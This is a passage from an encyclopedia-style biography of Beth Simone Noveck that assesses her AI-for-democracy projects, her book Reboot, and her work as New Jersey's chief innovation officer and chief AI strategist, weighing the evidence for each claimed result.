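The article's best figure on working practice comes from Pennsylvania, where 175 state employees trained to use ChatGPT reported saving an average of 95 minutes on the days they used it. The figure is based on the employees' own estimates and does not separate the effect of the training from that of the software. The article also describes an untrained child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, who pasted confidential family details into ChatGPT and missed that the court report it drafted played down signs of danger. This case is a good reason to offer training, but it doesn't show that training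 would have prevented the mistakes.

### AI for Impact

Noveck's other large program at Northeastern, AI for Impact, pays student fellows to take time away from their studies and build AI tools for government agencies and civic groups. The code is open source, so other agencies can reuse it. The program's projects include tools to give voters accurate information and to speed up the investigation of civil rights complaints.

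Noveck's usual example is a tool for parents of children with disabilities. In the United States, such a child has an Individualized Education Program (IEP), which lists the services the school district must provide, such as counseling or extra time on tests. It can run to 50 or 100 pages of legal and technical language. A parent who can't follow it will struggle to notice when the school leaves something out.

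The fellows worked with Innovate Public Schools, a California group, on a free tool that translates, simplifies and summarizes the plan. Parents, none of them native English speakers, helped design it from the start through focus groups, testing and leadership roles. Noveck reports that families felt more confident and better able to fight for what their children needed. As with InnovateUS, this is evidence about confidence, and she gives no figures on whether children later received more of the services due to them or on how accurately the tool summarizes a plan, which matters because parents may rely on the summary in a dispute.

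In the podcast, Noveck conceded that a shorter, simpler plan would be better. She defended the tool as a way to help families now, because governments don't have time to rewrite every complicated document and the policy behind it.

### The argument of *Reboot*

Noveck brought these projects together in *Reboot: AI and the Race to Save Democracy*, which Yale University Press published on June 23, 2026. Its central claim is that AI lets institutions process public input they previously could not handle. She uses "democratic AI" to mean AI designed and governed to strengthen democratic institutions.

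The argument starts from the web, which made it much easier for people to address their government and so made it harder for the government to listen. When the Federal Communications Commission consulted on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, it received 22 million comments. She adds in her summary that the Obama transition team's call for suggestions in 2008 brought in 44,000 ideas, which the team could not make sense of. AI can now group similar comments, pick out points of agreement and translate or summarize the rest at low cost, so a government can consult routinely.

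In Brazil, she says, a small Senate staff uses AI to sort the public's questions, remove off-topic ones and match the rest to the right hearing. The Senate has also begun using it to detect when a bill being drafted resembles an idea that citizens have already submitted. In her written account, this second use comes after Joca's story, so Fernando's success is better evidence for opening up the legislature than for using AI.

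Bowling Green, Kentucky, is a closer test of the claim about volume. Nearly 8,000 people there contributed almost 4,000 ideas about the area's future and more than a million responses to them. AI tools helped the organizers group the ideas and find where people agreed. Noveck says the results are shaping a 25-year plan. A small staff could have read all the ideas without AI, but could hardly have found the patterns in a million responses.

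Noveck recently told a bipartisan congressional subcommittee how new technology could help Congress engage with the public and listen to it. The Committee on House Administration Democrats issued her witness biography, *Beth Simone Noveck Bio*. In the podcast, she recalled using the testimony to explain why listening had been so hard, and she did not mention any commitment from the members.

Her earlier research raises a difficulty for the argument. In 2021 she and six other scholars wrote a report on mass, computer-generated and fraudulent comments for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work. AI makes such comments easier both to write and to sort. An agency that could summarize 22 million comments would still need to know how many came from real people.

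The book also covers services and elections, where the results can be less certain than they seem. Los Angeles uses AI to predict who is likely to become homeless so that caseworkers can call them first. Noveck writes that 86 percent of the people in the program keep their housing. In the podcast she gave a success rate of 71 percent and said she did not quite know how the city measured it. Neither figure comes with a comparison group, and some of those people would have kept their homes without the call.

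Northeastern University School of Law's *Professor Beth Simone Noveck’s New Book Asks* (2026) describes Noveck's call to treat democratic renewal as a grand challenge, funded on the scale of space exploration or medical research, and to change what universities teach and study. She also wants governments to use their purchasing power to demand more transparent and explainable AI, and to keep testing it after buying it, because a tool may behave differently when its underlying model changes.

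### The objection about trust

Kirkus Reviews called Noveck's *Reboot* smart and incisive, and noted that she admits AI's problems with privacy, surveillance and bias. The reviewer thought that solutions to those problems, and AI's effects on different political systems, were too large a subject for the book to treat in depth.

In *Can AI save democracy?*, a review for the Australian magazine Inside Story, Cory Alpert (2026) made a more basic criticism. Alpert accepted that AI could improve services and called *Reboot* a serious book, but thought it wrongly treated a crisis of trust as a shortage of administrative capacity. In Alpert's view, citizens are angry because officials decide things for them, and better information processing won't change that. For example, an algorithm might choose a better bus route, but it would still be one "nobody asked for". Alpert added that much of the public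 now sees technology companies as the power that needs restraining, so a government run with their products may look even less trustworthy.

Noveck has a good answer to part of this. She and Alpert both hold that legitimacy comes from participation. Fernando did ask for the law on animal transport, and parents helped design the special-education tool. She is wary of the technology companies too. In the podcast she blamed social media firms for stirring up outrage to keep people looking at advertisements, and proposed that governments and communities build free, open tools on top of commercial AI models.

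Noveck cites very low figures for trust, including a finding that only 2 percent of Americans trust their government, but none of the examples in her summary or the podcast measures whether people trusted an institution more after it used AI to read what they wrote. They might trust it less if they suspected that the software had left them out. *Democracy's Compression Problem*, a 2026 post on her blog, Reboot Democracy, addresses this concern. It argues that an AI summary is never neutral, because condensing thousands of comments determines which ones officials notice. According to the post, a summary should therefore be faithful to what people said, preserve their disagreements, be traceable to the original comments, be open to challenge by the people it describes, and have a clear connection to a decision.

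Those standards would address much of Alpert's concern if governments met them. But they are hard to reconcile with an idea Alpert found near the end of *Reboot*, in which AI avatars of voters and their representatives debate the country's direction while the people get on with their lives. Noveck allows that humans could step back in, but using avatars would still remove the direct involvement that makes her Brazilian and Californian examples persuasive.

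### Honors

The National Democratic Institute, which promotes democracy around the world, honored Noveck as one of 18 civic innovators on December 10, 2013, according to NYU Wagner (2013). Apolitical, a learning network for public servants, named her among the 100 most influential people in digital government in 2018 and among the 100 most influential academics in government in December 2021. That month, the Stanford Social Innovation Review put *Solving Public Problems* on its 2021 reading list. Northeastern University describes this selection as "Best Book of the Year".

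## New Jersey's innovation and AI posts, 2018 to 2026

On August 13, 2018, Governor Phil Murphy appointed Noveck New Jersey's first chief innovation officer, with a seat in the cabinet, while she was also a professor at NYU. The post gave her a team that could build things, unlike her White House job, in which she had coordinated a policy that other agencies carried out.

Government Technology reported that the new officer was to make state services "more effective and agile", apply technology to public problems and base decisions on good data and "diverse collective intelligence", a phrase that resembles the language of her books. The state already had a chief technology officer, Chris Rein, whose office ran its networks and cybersecurity. She and Rein had discussed the "sometimes-blurry lines" between their titles before they started (Douglas, 2018, *Innovation Lead Will Help New Jersey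 Modernize Process, Support the Tech Economy*).

Her Office of Innovation hired engineers, designers, data scientists and policy staff. By December 2025 it had about a hundred people, counting consultants and students, she said in *Episode 9* (2025) of a podcast from Rutgers University's Heldrich Center, which studies work. "One annual grant" funded the office, according to StateScoop's *Under a new governor, New Jersey will keep its innovation office*, and the agencies it helped did not have to pay. The office's 2025 report does not state its budget.

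Noveck kept her university jobs throughout, and her academic and state work overlapped. InnovateUS, which she leads, trained New Jersey's employees. Her office worked on unemployment insurance with the Heldrich Center, where StateScoop's author page lists her as a visiting fellow. The center also published the main study of that project. Because of this overlap, there is little independent evidence about what her office achieved.

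### The pandemic site and the business portal

During the pandemic the office built Covid19.nj.gov, which answered questions in plain English and Spanish, such as where to get a vaccine. In her 2024 written testimony to a US Senate committee, *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience*, Noveck said the site "served 110 million people". New Jersey has about 9.5 million residents, so the figure presumably counts visits.

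Business.NJ.gov, which opened in March 2020, followed the same idea. Before then, someone starting a company had to search 15 state websites and open several accounts. The portal organizes the rules by what the owner has to do next rather than by agency. Owners have been able to register a company there since 2022, and about one in seven new New Jersey businesses now does so. Registrations through the portal had reached 65,000 by September 2025, though most of these businesses would presumably have registered without it.

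For the portal's own *2020–2025 Impact Report* (2025), staff surveyed 341 business owners who had used the portal and 395 who had not, and found that users started their businesses 25 days sooner on average. They multiplied the working hours gained by the average earnings of a small business owner and by the number of companies formed through the portal in 2024, and estimated $167.7 million in extra earnings.

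According to a footnote, the survey did not control for the type or size of business. A freelance designer needs fewer permits than a restaurant and may be more likely to register online, so the 25 days could partly reflect who chose the portal. The dollar estimate assumes that owners would have earned nothing extra while they waited. It is provisional, according to the footnotes, but the New Jersey Office of Innovation's *2025 Impact Report* (2025) repeats it without that warning and describes it as payroll.

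### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance was the office's hardest test and is its best documented project. New Jersey received 7,910 new claims in the first week of March 2020 and 155,454 two weeks later. The claims went into a mainframe running COBOL, a programming language from 1959. The online application dated from 2004, according to *NJ Digital Experience Agency Program Solutions* (2025), the state's entry for a National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) award.

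*New Jersey's Worker-centered Approach to Improving the Administration of Unemployment Insurance* (Evermore, 2023) describes the work. The state's labor department chose the first problem. Claimants had to confirm every week that they were still eligible, and the department gave each of them a 30-minute slot to protect the mainframe. The confirmation page did not work properly on phones, which 52 percent of visitors were using, so people without a computer could miss their slot. Because the old system could not handle longer slots, the team left the mainframe alone. Within weeks, it made the page work on phones and simplified the questions.

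It then moved on to the application itself, with help from the US Department of Labor and the US Digital Service, a White House technology unit. The state released a first version in April 2022. The designers learned what to change in several ways:

- Legal Services of New Jersey, which represents claimants, sent the labor department a weekly list of their problems. The two sometimes settled 60 of them in a two-hour call.
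- Staff read posts by New Jersey residents on Reddit's unemployment forum.
- Researchers showed people a draft notice and asked "What is this notice telling you?", since people will often say they understand something when they don't.

One question had asked whether claimants were "able and available" for work. The new version asks, "Can you start full-time work immediately?"

Claimants contributed by showing where they got stuck, which is much easier to ask of the public than the technical expertise Peer-to-Patent had sought from volunteers. The state paid people who took part in the testing.

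Evermore reports that applicants finished the new form 48 minutes faster on average. After the team redesigned its letters about appeals, the share of people responding rose from 60 to 80 percent. Both figures come from the state. A later release from the New Jersey Office of Innovation says the time to apply fell from nearly four hours to under 25 minutes, while Noveck told the Heldrich Center that it fell from almost an hour to "just a couple of minutes". The application clearly got shorter, but by how much is uncertain. The reported times may refer to different versions of the form or to different parts of the process, and nobody has published a measurement that reconciles them.

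Evermore is not fully independent either, because she had worked on the early stages of the federal pilots at the US Department of Labor, according to Route Fifty's *Inside the Department of Labor's collaboration with New Jersey to overhaul unemployment* (2024). But her study does include a view from outside management, that of a shop steward from the Communications Workers of America, the union for the department's frontline staff, who said of the new administration, "they listened. That is huge."

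Noveck shares the credit with many people. Gillian Gutierrez led the work inside the labor department, two contractors supplied engineers, and federal grants paid for much of it. Noveck's office contributed the method and some of the staff, including Dave Cole, who later succeeded her. The mainframe remained in place, and the state still described the old system as "brittle" in its 2025 award entry.

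### The AI Moonshot and a new post

Murphy announced an "AI Moonshot" in his State of the State address on January 9, 2024. He wanted the state government to catalyze AI research and use AI in public services, health and education. In the same speech he named Noveck the state's first chief AI strategist, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey Appoints Beth Noveck as First Chief AI Strategist*. Cole became chief innovation officer on January 31. He had joined the office in 2020, helped lead the technology for the state's vaccination program and co-founded the team that redesigned services for residents. In the office's *Impact Report 2024* (2024), he wrote that Noveck had "transformed an idea into an office".

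She stayed in that office, which Cole now led, and said that her job and Cole's "bleed into each other". Her job was to attract AI companies, help existing businesses adopt the technology, and work within government, mainly on training public employees.

The new post seems to have given her more influence than authority. The Office of Governor Phil Murphy's *Governor Murphy Announces Dave Cole as New Jersey State Chief Innovation Officer* (2024) assigned her to carry out the governor's vision, but mentioned no budget, no staff of her own and no power to direct agencies. Other officials held the formal powers. Rein's technology office issued the state's first rules on generative AI in a September 2023 circular. The attorney general issued the guidance that anti-discrimination law applies to AI, the Economic Development Authority gave grants to AI companies, and Cole's office built the tools.

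This was close to her position in the White House, and it is common among state AI officials. *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that the chief information officers' association surveyed 33 states and territories in November 2026. Of those that responded, 72 percent said their AI official had jurisdiction over every executive agency, but only 44 percent said the official could set statewide policy alone, and just over half said the official could enforce it. More than half had no dedicated AI budget. Noveck was early, since fewer than one state in five had such an official in 2023. She also had a governor's public backing, whereas most of the others got their posts through a directive from the state's chief information officer.

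### Testimony to the Senate

The day after Murphy's speech, Noveck testified to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, still under her old title. She said that generative AI "is not intelligent in any meaningful sense" and that it was most useful to government for analyzing text and data. MeriTalk reported that she thought the technology should act as a "co-pilot" for employees.

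Her twelve recommendations included that agencies answer questions around the clock, write in plain English, use AI to sort public comments and publish more data in machine-readable form. She also recommended that Congress make AI training free for all federal employees. At the time, the government's central personnel office had to charge agencies for its courses. She also asked for published data on whether training worked.

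Two of the recommendations deserve more caution than she gave them. She wanted agencies to translate all their material by machine, "even if imperfect". New Jersey had taken more care with its unemployment form. Volunteers there tested each Spanish version on two or three people, revised it and tested it again. They found that no single word for "paycheck" works across the Spanish-speaking world. A mistake matters more in a benefits form, where it can cost someone money, than in a tourist brochure. She also recommended requiring agencies to use AI against fraud, although she had just described a Michigan system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of people. Reviewers found 93 percent of its fraud findings wrong. She called for human oversight but did not say how much would be enough.

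The testimony also credited AI with part of the 48 minutes saved on unemployment applications, because it helped staff draft clearer emails to claimants. Evermore attributes the saving to the redesigned form and questions, and clearer emails would not shorten the form. AI may still have helped a little, since a designer used ChatGPT for first drafts when rewording forms.

### Rules, training and tools

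Noveck said that the state talked with its employees before introducing AI and that many asked whether a chatbot would replace them. Murphy answered that the tools were there to make their jobs more productive and enjoyable. An AI task force used AI to gather the views of thousands of residents and workers, and its report set goals for ethics, training, innovation and governance. Under the state's rules, employees must check and label what AI produces and must never enter private information.

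In December 2025, Noveck said 15,000 public employees had been trained. The state had given the same round number that July for users of its AI Assistant, an employee chatbot it had introduced a year earlier and paired with the training. The two groups may be largely the same people.

The state's published figures on its AI tools are as follows:

| Tool | What it does | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
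| NJ AI Assistant | Drafts, summarizes and translates text for employees | 15,000 users and more than 500,000 prompts in the first year; about $1 per user per month |
| Summer food benefits | Searches state databases for eligible children | About 100,000 more children in both 2024 and 2025, each receiving $120 |
| Data entry pilot | Copies information from PDFs and text files | 95 percent accuracy |
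| File-checking pilot | Tells people at once if a file they submit needs correcting | Corrections that took 10 to 40 days take minutes |

The food benefit is the most impressive of these, because it means about $24 million over two years for families who had been missing out. Use of the AI Assistant looks more modest, at about 33 prompts per user in a year, or fewer than one a week, though some people joined late.

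*New Jersey Named National Leader in AI Innovation in New Report* (2025), a release from Governor Phil Murphy's office, compares the Assistant's cost of $1 per user a month with about $20 for a commercial license, and reports that the tool is saving millions of dollars. For 15,000 people, the difference would be about $3.4 million a year. But the state would save that much only if it would otherwise have bought licenses for all of them, including occasional users, and the release doesn't specify whether the $1 includes the salaries of the people who built the tool.

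The 95 percent accuracy figure applies only to the data entry pilot, and the office does not say how many documents it tested or what it counted as an error. The office also says the tool "essentially" eliminates staff time on some tasks, but if one item in twenty is wrong, someone still has to check for errors.

The tool Noveck describes most often, a chatbot for business owners, has a simpler safeguard. She explained in the Brookings podcast that it gives only answers that a person has already checked (West and Noveck). Staff at the state's Business Action Center answer calls and messages about permits, taxes and grants, and the chatbot takes over when they go home. If someone asks a new question, the chatbot tells them to expect a reply by email the next day. An employee checks the answer and adds it to the database, and the next person who asks gets it within seconds.

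This design stops the chatbot from inventing a rule but adds some delay. The chatbot could still match a question to the wrong stored answer, or give one that is outdated because the law has changed. The state has published no error rate. It reports that 73 percent of people were happy with the portal's live chat in March 2025, but that service connects them to human experts.

Noveck was less consistent about telephone services. In December 2025 she said that people who call a New Jersey call center are "not getting a chat bot" but a person with better tools. In her earlier Senate testimony, she had said that 15 percent of callers to the property tax relief program were resolving their questions through self-service, including chatbots on the phone. This may well be good service, since other callers can reach a person sooner, but it is automation, and employees worried about their jobs might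 see it that way.

### Outside assessments

In July 2025, Code for America, a nonprofit that helps governments improve their technology, rated New Jersey "Advanced" in AI readiness, the top grade. Only two other states received it. The assessment covered leadership and governance, staff capacity and technical infrastructure. The grade is good evidence that the state had prepared more thoroughly than most, but weaker evidence of whether residents got better services as a result.

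Press coverage was mostly favorable. The StateScoop and Government Technology reports on the two posts, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Jersey digital innovation office that uses AI becomes permanent*, quote no union or privacy group on the AI program. Cole told the Inquirer that he hoped to give residents a single account for many agencies, which would share their data to fill in forms and suggest other benefits. Residents would choose whether to join, but the plan raises privacy questions because it would let the state combine more information about each person who did.

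### A permanent office and an uncertain departure

On January 5, 2026, two weeks before leaving office, Murphy signed a law turning the Office of Innovation into the New Jersey Innovation Authority, with a 13-member board that the governor appoints. The Senate had passed it 29 to 8 and the Assembly 61 to 13. A governor can no longer simply close the office, and it can now recover some costs from the agencies it works for. The law also lets the chief innovation officer hire engineers, lawyers and other staff outside the civil service rules (New Jersey Legislature (2026)). That should make recruiting faster, but staff hired this way lose protections that public employees usually have.

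The Inquirer reported that the law appeared to be the first of its kind. StateScoop made a similar claim but corrected it after learning that California had also put its digital team into law. The correction said New Jersey was the first to do so for a team under a cabinet member.

Murphy's successor, Mikie Sherrill, kept Cole as chief innovation officer (Governor-elect Mikie Sherrill, 2026). Sherrill's announcement did not mention Noveck, who was still chief AI strategist when the Inquirer described the office on January 6. A week later, the New Jersey Innovation Authority's *Innovation Updates* (2026) also gave her that title. By March, The GovLab listed both of her New Jersey jobs under previous public service.

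She therefore left between January 13 and March 2026, most likely around January 20, when Murphy's term ended. Neither she nor the state appears to have announced a date. She had told the Heldrich Center in December that her next project would be free AI training for ordinary people, "not focused on public sector". StateScoop's author page still listed her state title in June, probably because nobody had updated it. The House committee biography also lists the title, but it is undated and was online by December 2025, when she still held the post.

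There is no sign of a successor to Noveck. The State of New Jersey's June 2026 cabinet list shows Cole as head of the authority and no chief AI strategist, though Noveck's post may not have carried a cabinet seat. The authority still runs the AI tools.
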